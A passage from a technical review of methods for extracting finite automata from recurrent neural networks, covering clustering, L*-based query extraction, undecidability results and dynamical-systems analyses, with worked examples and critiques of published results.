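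Tasks that require more than the most recent symbols give better evidence. Under grammar 5, the first symbol of a string matters as much as the last. Wang and colleagues found that the automata extracted from one network trained on this grammar stayed at 67% accuracy through 750 rounds of training. At 800 rounds, the network stopped making errors and the extracted automaton became correct. Clustering hidden states by recent symbols alone could not have produced a correct automaton, so training must have organised the hidden states.

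### LISOR

Hou and Zhou extended extraction by clustering to gated networks with a method called LISOR. They compared the simple recurrent network with the MGU, which has one gate, the GRU, which has two, and the LSTM, which has three. The method has five steps:

1. Train the network, run it on a separate set of strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group the hidden states into $k$ clusters with k-means++, a version of k-means that chooses its starting centres more carefully. Each cluster is a state, and a separate start state stands for the point before the first symbol.
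3. Apply the network's own classifier to the centre of each cluster. If it gives a positive answer, the state is accepting.
4. For each symbol $s$, count how often the network moves from state $i$ to state $j$. Call this number $N_s(i,j)$.
5. Keep only the most frequent destination:

$$T(i,s) = \arg\max_j N_s(i,j)$$

Here is an invented example in which a network should accept strings without two 0s in a row. The researchers run it on 100 strings with an average length of six. K-means finds clusters A, B and C, and S is the start state. The network's classifier accepts the centres of A and B and rejects the centre of C. These are the counts:

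| From | On 0: to A | to B | to C | On 1: to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 80 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

Taking the largest count for each state and symbol gives the transition table:

| State | On 0 | On 1 | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | B | A | – |
| A | B | A | Yes |
| B | C | A | Yes |
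| C | C | C | No |

This automaton solves the task because a string enters C at its second consecutive 0 and never leaves. But the table omits 40 of the 600 recorded steps, including 30 in which the network read a 1 in C and moved to A, as if it had not read the two 0s. On the string 1001, the automaton goes from S through A, B and C and stays in C, so it rejects the string. If the network moves to A at the last step, it will probably accept the string. Omitting these steps hides the network's mistake, because the extracted automaton gives the correct answer.

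Hou and Zhou argue that discarding transitions loses information, so the automaton "has no chance" of being more accurate than its network. The example shows that this does not follow, because discarded transitions can be errors, and removing them can raise accuracy. They do not report what share of the transitions they discarded, but discarding them cut four states off from the rest of one automaton extracted from an LSTM.

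Their evidence that gated networks form clusters is also weaker than it looks. They plotted 400 hidden states in two dimensions and saw about 9 to 11 groups for three of the four networks. The 100 four-symbol test strings of their first task would produce 400 hidden states, one per symbol. If the points came from those strings, at most 30 of the states could be distinct, because each state depends only on the symbols read so far, and there are only 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 strings of one to four 0s and 1s. Many points would then coincide whatever the network had learned. A plot from an untrained network would have shown how much of the grouping came from training.

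The recorded points may not capture the network's whole state, either. Each network has three layers of ten hidden units, and what it does next depends on all three layers, but the points have only ten dimensions and so appear to come from a single layer.

### Adding the position in the string

Hou and Zhou also tried a variant, k-means-x, based on the idea that hidden states close together in one string should belong together. Before clustering, they add one extra number for each string in the collection. For the hidden state at position $j$ of string $i$, the $i$-th extra number is $j$ and the others are zero:

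$$(h_1, \dots, h_d,\; 0, \dots, 0, j, 0, \dots, 0)$$

Two hidden states at positions 5 and 6 of the same string are then only slightly farther apart than before, but two identical hidden states at position 5 of different strings are $\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7.1$ apart. Without the extra numbers, two states of ten hidden units with values between −1 and 1 can be at most 6.3 apart. The researchers do not mention rescaling the extra numbers. Unless they did, these numbers can contribute more to the distance than all the hidden units together.

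This makes it hard to interpret the clusters as states of the network. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* gives the standard definition, under which two states are the same if and only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Identical hidden states always meet this condition, because the network computes its next step only from the hidden state and the next symbol, not the string's number in the researchers' collection. K-means-x may nevertheless separate identical hidden states only because their strings have different numbers. It could still produce an accurate automaton, but its clusters partly describe the data set.

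### Cluster counts and gates

Hou and Zhou use two artificial tasks: recognising the string 0110 among the 16 possible four-symbol strings, and accepting strings without three consecutive 0s. For each network, they increased the number of clusters until the automaton reached 100% accuracy on the first task or 70% on the second. The table gives the average number of clusters over five trained networks of each kind.

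| Network | Gates | "0110", k-means++ | "0110", k-means-x | "000", k-means++ | "000", k-means-x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0 | 11 | 10.6 | 72.2 | 56.2 |
| MGU | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13.6 | 12.2 |
| GRU | 2 | 11.2 | 19.6 | 159.4 | 157.2 |
| LSTM | 3 | 14.6 | 25.2 | 31.8 | 34.4 |

A person could write an automaton for "0110" with five states besides the start: one for each correct beginning (0, 01, 011 and 0110) and one for strings that have gone wrong. The best MGU and the best simple network both matched this. One simple network and one LSTM needed 22 clusters, which is close to a separate state for each of the 30 possible beginnings, so their automata are closer to lists of the strings than to explanations.

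Hou and Zhou conclude that a recurrent network needs a gate but that fewer gates are better. The MGU had the lowest average on both tasks, but on "000", the LSTM with three gates needed far fewer clusters than the GRU with two. Results also varied a lot between trials. On "0110", the simple network needed the same number of clusters as the MGU in two of the five trials, and one GRU needed 25 while the others needed between 7 and 9. (The five GRU trials average 11.4, slightly more than the reported 11.2.) In three of the five k-means++ trials on "000", the GRU's automaton did not reach 70% with 200 clusters, the most they tried. Hou and Zhou counted these failures as 201, so the true average is higher than 159.4.

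The "000" results are poor for every kind of network. The task is Tomita grammar 4, which a four-state automaton can recognize, and Wang and colleagues extracted perfect automata for it. If the test strings were uniformly random with lengths from 5 to 20, an automaton that rejected everything would be right about 57% of the time. No network solved the task completely, and the large cluster counts may partly reflect how poorly some of them learned it.

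Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared architectures on all seven Tomita grammars in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They found that for most kinds of network, extraction became less successful as the grammar became more complex. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison on the same grammars in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*. They obtained the most stable automata from a second-order network without gates, the type that Omlin and Giles had used.

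### Two-state automata for film reviews

Hou and Zhou then trained the four kinds of network to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They used 2,000 reviews for training and extracted automata from another 200. They tried 2 to 20 clusters and reported results for two, because smaller numbers worked better. Each word in the reviews is a separate symbol.

In these automata, the words that cause a move from a rejecting state to an accepting one are mostly positive, such as "wonderful" and "spectacular", with a few exceptions such as "painful". Words that cause the opposite move include "dullest" and "mediocre". This suggests that the clusters capture something about sentiment.

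But a word in a review can affect a two-state automaton in only four ways: it can leave the state unchanged, switch it, or set it to accepting or to rejecting regardless of what it was before. Once a word sets the state, earlier words cannot affect the verdict. The automaton cannot weigh ten words of praise against two complaints, while a network with ten hidden units per layer can keep a running balance. If the automaton described the network's decisions, shuffling the words before the last word that sets the state would not change the network's answer, but Hou and Zhou did not test this.

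The MGU networks classified 81.8% of the reviews correctly on average. Their automata scored 70.1% with k-means++ and 74.0% with k-means-x, and agreed with the networks on 74.9% and 77.8% of the reviews. Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. The published averages therefore determine how often each combination occurred:

| Share of reviews | k-means++ | k-means-x |
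|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63.4% | 66.8% |
| Both wrong | 11.5% | 11.0% |
| Only the network right | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Only the automaton right | 6.7% | 7.2% |

If the automata had made their mistakes independently of the networks, they would have agreed with them on about 63% and 65% of the reviews. They agree more often than that and share about three-fifths of the networks' mistakes, but they still give a different answer on roughly one review in four.

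Even this may overstate how well the automata would do on new reviews. Hou and Zhou built the automata from the same 200 reviews they tested them on, so that every word in the test would appear in the transition table. They used the network's hidden states on those reviews to build the table, but not the correct labels. If a word occurs only once in the 200 reviews, its only recorded transition comes from the same review on which the automaton is tested. A new review would contain words with no transitions. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this by extracting automata that can handle very large or infinite alphabets.

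Sparse data may also explain why more clusters did not help. Dividing the hidden states more finely should let an automaton follow its network more closely, but it also spreads the few occurrences of each word over more states. Many transition counts would then be zero or one, too low to show which state the network usually enters next.

### Fidelity or accuracy

Hou and Zhou call the automaton "more trustable" than the network and suggest that it could replace the network where lives are at stake. Their reasons are that a person can follow the automaton's steps and that it agrees with the network more often than with the correct labels. They conclude from this agreement that the automaton reflects the network's decision process.

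The results on film reviews do not support the first part of this claim if trust means relying on the answer. When an automaton and its MGU network disagreed, the network was right about 70% of the time. As for the second part, the automata agreed with their networks more often than with the labels, but one would expect that of any rough imitation of an imperfect model. For example, a copy of the network's answers with a tenth of them changed at random would also match the network better than the labels.

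In an earlier paper, *Rule Extraction* (2004), Zhou had explained why fidelity (agreement with the network) and accuracy (agreement with the correct answers) can conflict. When the network is wrong on an input, rules that copy the mistake lose accuracy, and rules that correct it lose fidelity. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and resolves it by asking what the rules are for. He argues that someone who wants an accurate and readable model should judge the rules by accuracy and ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to understand the network should do the opposite, and should not welcome rules that outperform it, because such rules "cannot tell us how the trained network actually works". Kolen had made a similar distinction in *Fool's Gold*, noting that the network's dynamics may not matter to an engineer who only wants the automaton and throws the network away.

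By this standard, the best automata of Omlin and Giles and of Wang and colleagues are good models of a grammar. Hou and Zhou set out to interpret the network, so fidelity is the relevant measure for LISOR. They write that they need not worry about the dilemma because their automata are always less accurate than the networks. This is mostly reasonable for a single MGU automaton, because correcting the 15% to 18% of reviews that only the network classified correctly would improve both fidelity and accuracy. The dilemma would arise only for reviews that the network misclassified.

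However, their own results contradict the general claim. When they combined the five MGU automata from k-means-x by majority vote, accuracy rose to 85.0%, above the networks' 81.8%. The vote must therefore differ from a network with 81.8% accuracy on at least 3.2% of the reviews, and it may differ much more often. Hou and Zhou report the vote's accuracy but not its agreement with any network. It is also unclear which network the vote would explain, since it combines automata from five of them.

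The improvement is also small and could easily be due to chance. On 200 reviews, 85.0% is 170 correct answers and 81.8% is about 164. A majority vote of the five networks would be a fairer comparison, and it might have improved accuracy by just as much.

All of these networks are small, with ten hidden units per layer in Hou and Zhou's experiments, and most of the tasks have a known correct automaton, which makes it easy to check whether the extraction has recovered the grammar. To check whether the network uses the clusters as states, researchers would have to intervene, for example by replacing a hidden state with another from the same cluster and testing whether the network's later outputs stay the same.

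## Finite automata from queries to the recurrent network

Clustering fixes the possible states before the automaton is compared with the network, whereas query-based extraction uses that comparison to build the automaton. It starts with the smallest automaton that fits the network's outputs on a few strings, searches for a string that the two classify differently, and uses that string to improve the automaton. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced this approach for recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, using the L* algorithm from Dana Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987).

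### The L* algorithm

L* learns an unknown regular language from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton recognises the language. If it doesn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

The algorithm records the answers in a table. Each row stands for the beginning of a string, $u$, and each column for an ending, $v$. The entry is 1 if the combined string $uv$ is in the language and 0 otherwise. Two beginnings with identical rows count as the same state, because no ending tried so far distinguishes them.

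The table must be closed and consistent before L* can build an automaton from it. It is closed if adding any symbol to a beginning in the table gives a string whose row matches that of a beginning already there. It is consistent if two beginnings with matching rows still have matching rows after the same symbol is added to both. If the table is not closed, L* adds a row, and if it is not consistent, L* adds a column. Once both conditions hold, each distinct row becomes a state. The row for the empty string, ε, is the start state, and a state is accepting if its entry in the ε column is 1. Reading the symbol $a$ leads from the row for $u$ to the row for $ua$.

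Take the two-state parity language, which contains the strings with an odd number of 1s. L* starts with ε as its only row and its only column. The entry is 0, because the empty string has no 1s. Adding a 0 gives the same row, but adding a 1 gives a new one, so the table is not closed and L* adds 1 as a beginning. It then checks 10 and 11:

| Beginning | Ending ε | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | State "Even" |
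| 1 | 1 | State "Odd" |
| 0 | 0 | Matches Even |
| 10 | 1 | Matches Odd |
| 11 | 0 | Matches Even |

Five membership queries have produced the correct automaton, and the teacher accepts it.

Now suppose that the language contains only the strings with exactly one 1. All five answers are the same as before, so L* proposes the parity automaton again. This time the teacher returns a counterexample such as 111, which the automaton accepts although it has three 1s. L* adds 111 and its beginnings as rows. The rows for ε and 11 are both 0, but adding a 1 gives 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The table is therefore inconsistent, and L* adds the ending 1 as a column:

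| Beginning | Ending ε | Ending 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 1 | No 1 yet |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | One 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | More than one 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | More than one 1 |

The three distinct rows are the states of the correct automaton. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far, and given a perfect teacher, it ends with the smallest automaton for the language.

### Equivalence queries for a network

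A trained network can easily serve as the teacher for membership queries, since one only has to run it on the string. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues answered them approximately, using the network's hidden states.

They divide the hidden space into regions and build a second automaton from it by following one hidden state from each region, as Omlin and Giles had done. But they start with a single region that covers the whole space. They explore this second automaton and the L* candidate in parallel, noting which candidate state goes with each region. Two kinds of conflict can arise:

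1. The network and the candidate give different answers for a string. That string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve the candidate.
2. Two strings, $w_1$ and $w_2$, lead to the same region but to different states of the candidate. Because the candidate has no redundant states, some ending $s$ must produce different answers from those two states. The researchers run the network on $w_1s$ and $w_2s$. If it disagrees with the candidate on either, they have a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the network itself distinguishes the two strings, so the region is too coarse and they split it.

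They split a region with a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary as far as possible from the points on either side. Each split adds one region, so the partition grows only where it has proved too coarse. They accept the candidate when the exploration finishes without a conflict.

The earlier example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a network accepts exactly the strings with one 1, and L* has proposed the parity automaton. At first, ε and 1 share the only region but lead to different candidate states. The network rejects ε and accepts 1, as the candidate does, so the region splits. If the hidden state after 11 falls in the same region as the hidden state after 1, another conflict causes another split, and the search goes on to find the counterexample 111. If it falls in the region of ε, there is no conflict, because the candidate also returns to its start state after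 11. The search has already explored that region, so it stops and accepts the wrong automaton.

Weiss and colleagues took precautions against such early acceptance. They made the first split much finer, cutting the space along up to ten dimensions at once. For the smaller languages, they also tested 100 random strings of up to ten symbols before accepting a candidate, which would almost certainly expose the error in this example. In one set of experiments, the automata agreed with their networks on 88% to 100% of test strings with these precautions, and on only 54% to 75% without them.

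The method never returns a false counterexample, because it checks each one against the network. Every state in the final automaton therefore reflects a difference in how the network classifies actual strings. But the method accepts an automaton when its search finds no disagreement with the network, which doesn't prove that the two are equivalent.

### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

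In a longer version of the paper, *Extracting Automata from RNNs using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), Weiss and colleagues tested the method on gated networks much larger than those of Omlin and Giles. It recovered each of the seven Tomita grammars in under a second. They then generated 30 random automata with five or ten states and trained 180 networks on them, with 50 to 500 hidden units per layer. Where the networks had perfect test scores, the extracted automata agreed with them on all the sampled strings, including those of 1,000 symbols. Extraction by k-means did about as well on most of the GRUs but considerably worse on the LSTMs.

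The size of an extracted automaton can reveal errors that don't show up in test accuracy. Ten of the LSTMs were trained on languages that need five states and had an average test accuracy of 100%, but their extracted automata averaged 10.8 states. L* never produces an automaton with more states than the teacher's language requires, so at least some of these networks must have misclassified strings outside the test set.

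In one case, an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Extraction then revealed that it also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Each took less than four seconds to find. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample beyond the one valid address the researchers had supplied. This is unsurprising because the alphabet has 38 characters, so only about one random string in two million ends in ".net".

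A counterexample shows only that the candidate automaton and the network disagree, not that the network is wrong. The search found seven counterexamples for the email network, and the network had classified four of them correctly. Someone who knows the intended rule has to decide which strings the network got wrong.

The email experiment also failed as an explanation. After 178 seconds, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. The search was still useful as a test, because three short strings showed that the network had not learned the rule.

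Networks trained on balanced parentheses gave a similar result, and the intermediate automata were clearer. The strings could also contain letters, which don't affect whether the parentheses balance. The first counterexamples were "))", "(())" and "((()))", and successive automata were correct to increasing depths of nesting. Within 400 seconds, they reached a depth of eight for both a GRU and an LSTM. With random sampling instead, they reached depths of only two and three, because random strings are rarely both balanced and deeply nested. Near the end, the search found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, although the network had made no errors on about 44,600 training strings.

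### Variants of the method

Some later methods change how the search for counterexamples works, while others avoid equivalence queries or extend the approach to networks with numerical outputs.

Merrill and Tsilivis did not use equivalence queries in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022). They built a prefix tree, an automaton that memorises a finite set of strings by giving each possible beginning its own state. They then merged states that the network represented similarly, so they didn't have to choose the number of states in advance. The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars. It needed less data when they kept training a network after it had learned the language perfectly. They suggest that further training draws together the hidden states that represent the same automaton state.

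L* can also be used without examining the network's hidden states, by relying on conformance testing, a technique from software engineering. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) uses the candidate automaton to guide the choice of test strings. Because the method needs only inputs and outputs, it also works on other architectures. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) reports that a similar approach won first place in TAYSIR, a competition in extracting simple models from trained networks.

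For a network that outputs a probability rather than a yes or no, researchers extract a weighted automaton, which attaches a number to each transition. In the simplest kind, the probability of a string is the product of the numbers along its path. Suppose state A reads 0 with probability 0.5 and stays in A, reads 1 with probability 0.3 and moves to B, or ends the string with probability 0.2. State B reads 0 with probability 0.6 and returns to A, or ends the string with probability 0.4. Starting from A, the string 01 has probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06.

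Exact matching of rows fails here because two rows of measured probabilities are almost never identical. Nearly equal rows can be treated as the same state, but near-equality is not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, 0.10 matches 0.14 and 0.14 matches 0.18, but 0.10 does not match 0.18. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, report that Weiss and colleagues extended L* to this setting by sampling strings to answer equivalence queries. They proved that the procedure converges with high probability under a relaxed definition of equivalence.

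Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2026), in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, kept the partition of Weiss and colleagues but replaced the support vector machine with a simpler boundary. If hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$ must be separated, the boundary is the flat surface halfway between them:

$$z \cdot x + b = 0, \qquad z = h_2 - h_1, \qquad b = -z \cdot \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2}$$

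For $h_1 = (1, 1)$ and $h_2 = (3, 1)$, this gives $2x_1 - 4 = 0$, a vertical line at $x_1 = 2$. Each hidden state in the region falls on the same side as the nearer of $h_1$ and $h_2$.

They trained one LSTM and one GRU on each of 27 languages and limited each extraction to ten seconds. The extracted automaton agreed with its network on 100% of test strings, rounded to the nearest percentage point, for 25 of the LSTMs and 23 of the GRUs. Extraction was significantly faster than with support vector machines. However, the test strings had at most 15 symbols, so the results do not show whether the automata match the networks on longer strings.

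One of the two LSTM failures was on the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. An automaton for this language has to remember the last five symbols, which takes $2^5 = 32$ states. Extraction stopped at 28 states with 68% agreement. In the other failure, agreement was 94%, but the published precision and F1 score imply that the automaton accepted only about 11% of the strings that the network accepted. Agreement was high because both rejected most strings.

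### A comparison across 3,600 networks

Dave and colleagues compared query-based extraction with clustering on a much larger scale. They trained 3,600 networks, then extracted 3,600 automata with L* and 18,000 by quantisation (clustering with k-means or a self-organising map). The body of the paper gives 3,200 networks and 16,000 automata by quantisation, but the larger numbers match the design, which has four kinds of network, eleven grammars, five sizes and ten random seeds, plus partially trained networks for seven of the grammars. Four of the grammars were Dyck languages, which consist of balanced parentheses of several types.

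On the Tomita grammars, the two methods produced automata of similar accuracy when the networks were fully trained, but the number of states was much less stable with L*. For grammar 5, which needs four states, L* sometimes extracted more than 200, while clustering gave fewer than ten for most seeds. Dave and colleagues also stopped training some networks once they passed 85% accuracy. From the partially trained LSTMs and GRUs, L* failed to extract valid automata for grammars 3 and 7, whereas clustering still gave fairly stable results.

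The researchers conclude that clustering is the more stable method, especially for imperfect networks. That stability is useful for recovering the grammar, but an accurate description of a network that misclassifies 10% or 15% of strings may well require hundreds of states. The stability measure is also ambiguous because it is the standard deviation of test accuracy over ten seeds, each of which produces a different network. On grammar 6, the accuracy of the LSTMs, GRUs and MIRNNs (networks that approximate second-order connections) already varied by 16 to 26 percentage points before extraction. The comparison also favours clustering in one respect, because the researchers extracted five automata per network and kept the one that did best on validation strings.

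The automata extracted for the Dyck languages are harder to defend as faithful descriptions of the networks. LSTMs and GRUs could reach nearly 100% accuracy on these languages, but the automata L* extracted from them often did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Dave and colleagues observed that the outcome depended heavily on the first counterexamples. This was a particular problem for the Dyck languages because random strings seldom contain the nested pairs needed to correct an early candidate, as Weiss and colleagues had also shown.

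### Time limits, alphabets and undecidable questions

L* does not tolerate noise. If a network makes scattered mistakes, each one that the search finds can add states to the automaton, and every new state means more strings to check. Weiss and colleagues measured the effect on networks with test accuracies of only 74% to 79%, trained on languages with ten states and ten symbols. None of the extractions reached equivalence in time, so the researchers used the last candidate. Raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the average size of the automata from 113–141 states to 728–830. Agreement with the networks on training strings rose by only four to six percentage points, to 82–90%. An automaton with 800 states and ten symbols has 8,000 transitions, far too many to follow by hand.

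Large alphabets are a problem for L* even when few states are needed, because it must check what every symbol does in every state. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a two-state automaton has 20,000 transitions, and each takes at least one membership query. Unlike L*, clustering can ignore words that do not occur in its sample, as LISOR did with film reviews. State merging does not solve this problem either, and *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* lists larger alphabets and state spaces as future work.

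If the network has learned a language that is not regular, no finite automaton can match it exactly. For balanced parentheses with one type of bracket, an automaton that is correct to depth $d$ needs $d + 2$ states: one for each depth from 0 to $d$, and one for strings with an unmatched closing bracket. Each deeper counterexample leads to a slightly larger automaton, and the process could continue forever. A reader may be able to infer the general rule from the sequence of automata, although no single automaton represents it.

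Any method of checking equivalence also has mathematical limits. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that checking two deterministic finite automata for equivalence takes polynomial time, so it is practical to compare an L* candidate with an automaton built from regions of the hidden space. For comparisons with the network itself, Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a weighted automaton and a recurrent language model give every string the same weight. Their result applies to networks whose single hidden layer replaces negative values with zero. They also proved that a related question is undecidable when a threshold turns the network's output into acceptance or rejection.

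The proofs rely on the ability of such networks to simulate a Turing machine by storing a stack of symbols in the digits of a single number. A network could match a simple automaton while a given Turing machine runs and differ from it if the machine halts. A general equivalence test would then decide whether any given machine halts, which Turing showed to be impossible.

This argument requires numbers of unlimited precision, which real networks do not have. A network with 50 hidden units stored as 32-bit numbers has at most $2^{1600}$ hidden states, so it is technically a finite automaton. One could in principle compare it with another automaton, but there are far too many possible states for this to be practical. Marzouk and de la Higuera also showed that the problem remains hard when restricted to a finite set of strings. For networks that define valid probability distributions, approximating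 the largest difference from an automaton on such a set is NP-hard, and their proof extends readily to LSTMs and to networks of finite precision. These worst-case results do not rule out a proof of equivalence for a particular trained network, but they explain why general extraction methods rely on approximate checks.

### The accepted language and the hidden states

Perfect answers to every equivalence query would show only that the automaton and the network accept the same strings. L* defines its states by how the network classifies possible continuations. Two networks that accept the same language therefore give the same smallest automaton, even if their hidden states have nothing in common. For parity, a network that counts the 1s would yield the same two states, Even and Odd, as one that only switches between two values.

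Weiss and colleagues use hidden states mainly to find counterexamples. The automaton they return comes from the L* table, not from the regions of hidden-state space. In the time-limit experiments, they also measured automata built directly from those regions, which described the networks' behaviour less accurately. These automata agreed with the networks on 61% to 70% of strings, compared with 76% to 90% for the L* candidates.

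Wickramasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that close agreement does not mean the automaton has captured the network's exact internal behaviour, but they write that it captures the network's decision-making logic, including how the network processes a sequence to produce an output. Agreement on outputs does not support that stronger claim. If the automaton accepts exactly the same language as the network, each hidden state the network reaches can be assigned to an automaton state according to the outputs the network would give for every possible continuation of the sequence. But such an assignment exists for any network that accepts the language, including one whose hidden states for Even and Odd are too intermixed for a simple boundary to separate.

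## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems, and networks trained to have discrete states

The hidden state of a recurrent network can take any value in a continuous range, so its design does not give it the discrete states of an automaton. An automaton extracted with L* cannot show whether training has produced such states. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of quantities that change by a fixed rule, explains how they can arise.

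### Fixed points and attraction

A fixed point is a hidden state that the network's update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. It is stable, and called an attractor, if the network returns to it after a small disturbance. Take a network with one unit and no input:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(w\,h_t), \qquad w = 2$$

This unit has fixed points at 0, 0.96 and −0.96. If it starts at 0.1, it moves through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94 and settles at 0.96. If it starts at −0.1, it settles at −0.96. It therefore stores one bit, the sign of its starting value.

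Linearisation shows why it settles where it does. Close to a fixed point $h^*$, the curve is nearly a straight line, so each step multiplies a small deviation δ by the slope there:

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx w\,(1 - h^{*2})\,\delta_t$$

At 0 the slope is 2, so small deviations double at each step and the point is unstable. At ±0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so small deviations shrink to about a sixth of their size at each step. If $w$ were between 0 and 1, the only fixed point would be 0, and the unit would gradually lose the bit it stores.

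A strong enough input $x_t$, added inside the tanh, can flip the stored bit. With the unit at 0.96, an input of −1 moves it to 0.72, and it then returns to 0.96. An input of −3 moves it to about −0.8, and it settles at −0.96. The unit recovers from small disturbances and switches state after large ones, much like a two-state automaton. These states can last indefinitely, unlike the clusters Kolen found in untrained networks, which reflected only the most recent symbols.

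### Fixed points in trained networks

With many units, the slope becomes a matrix, the Jacobian, and deviations can shrink in some directions while growing in others. A fixed point with both kinds of direction is a saddle. Running a network leads to its attractors but almost never to its saddles. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, found both kinds by minimising

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(h)|^2$$

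where $F(h)$ is the velocity of the hidden state. The function $q$ is zero only at fixed points, and it is small at "slow points", where the state drifts so gradually that linearisation still works. They started the search from many hidden states that the network had visited while doing its task.

One of Sussillo and Barak's networks had 1,000 units and had to store three bits, each set by brief pulses of +1 or −1 on its own input. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. To test what the saddles did, they gradually strengthened a pulse that should flip one bit. As the pulse got stronger, the network's path came closer to a saddle and then crossed to the other attractor. An eight-state automaton would describe the same memory,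 but it would not show how strong a pulse has to be to flip a bit.

A second network had to output the average of the last two pulses, which could take any value in a range. It stored the two values as a position on a nearly flat sheet of slow points, with only two true fixed points. Because this memory is continuous, dividing the sheet into cells would give an automaton whose states depend on the size of the cells. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on harder ones.

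Fixed points are also less informative when a new symbol arrives at every step. In a network that solves parity, the hidden state can stay the same while the input is 0, but it must alternate between a state for Even and a state for Odd while the input is 1. The important question is then whether all the strings that should lead to Even end at the same few hidden states.

### From a tree of strings to an automaton

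Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a network with 100 units on the parity of every string of up to ten 0s and 1s. At intervals during training, they extracted an automaton by treating the hidden state after each string as a state of the automaton and merging hidden states that were almost identical.

At first, the small random weights produced only a few states, with arbitrary outputs. The automaton then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every string, so the network had in effect memorised the training set. The states began to merge around the time the training error reached zero. Once every transition led back to an existing state, the error dropped at the same time for strings of all lengths, including those of 10,000 symbols.

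The merging is surprising, because the training objective does not reward it. Van Rossem and Saxe explain it by continuity. Suppose two strings require the same answers from now on, and the network already handles one of them correctly. Moving the other's hidden state towards the first also moves its output towards the right answer, so gradient descent tends to bring them together. In their simplified model of two nearby hidden states, the final distance $D$ satisfies

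$$D^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}A^2 + B^2}$$

Here $B$ measures how much the correct answers differ after the two strings, over all the continuations in the training data. $A$ is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of those continuations. If the answers ever differ, $B$ is positive and the states stay apart. If they always agree, $D$ is zero whenever $A$ is negative, which happens roughly when

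$$N \cdot G^{\,n-m} > C$$

$N$ is the number of continuations, $m$ the length of the shorter string and $n$ the length of the shortest continuation. $G$, which is below 1, is the factor by which the untrained network's update shrinks distances, and $C$ is an unknown constant. More data, smaller initial weights and longer strings therefore make merging more likely.

The experiments agree with the model on these points. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged required the same future answers, and merging began only above a certain string length. When the researchers varied the amount of data and the initial weights, every network fitted its training set perfectly, but accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from 50% to 100% at a boundary. The networks on the 50% side had memorised a tree, while those on the 100% side had formed a finite automaton.

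This is better evidence about the computation than a match between answers, because the automaton comes from the hidden states. A network that counted the 1s would have kept producing new states. But the automaton extracted at the end of training still had far more than two states. Many short strings had their own states, and the automaton was reduced to Even and Odd only after a standard minimisation algorithm was applied. The two-state diagram correctly describes what the network computes but leaves out this redundancy.

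Van Rossem and Saxe call the generalisation infinite, since two identical hidden states must stay identical after any further input. However, their extraction allows a small difference between states, which could grow over thousands of steps. For the generalisation to be infinite, the network must also shrink such differences, as the one-unit example does near ±0.96. The test on 10,000 symbols suggests that it does but does not prove it. Their model ignores noise and any interaction beyond pairs of states, and it needs a modification to explain why the tree forms first. They obtained similar results on tasks defined by random automata.

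### Discrete output from a noisy orbit

Networks can also produce discrete output without settling into fixed internal states. A hidden Markov model is a random process that jumps between a few states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained simple recurrent networks with only random noise as input to produce sequences with the same statistics as such models. In the simplest case, the hidden Markov model had two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step. One state nearly always emitted the first of three symbols, and the other the third.

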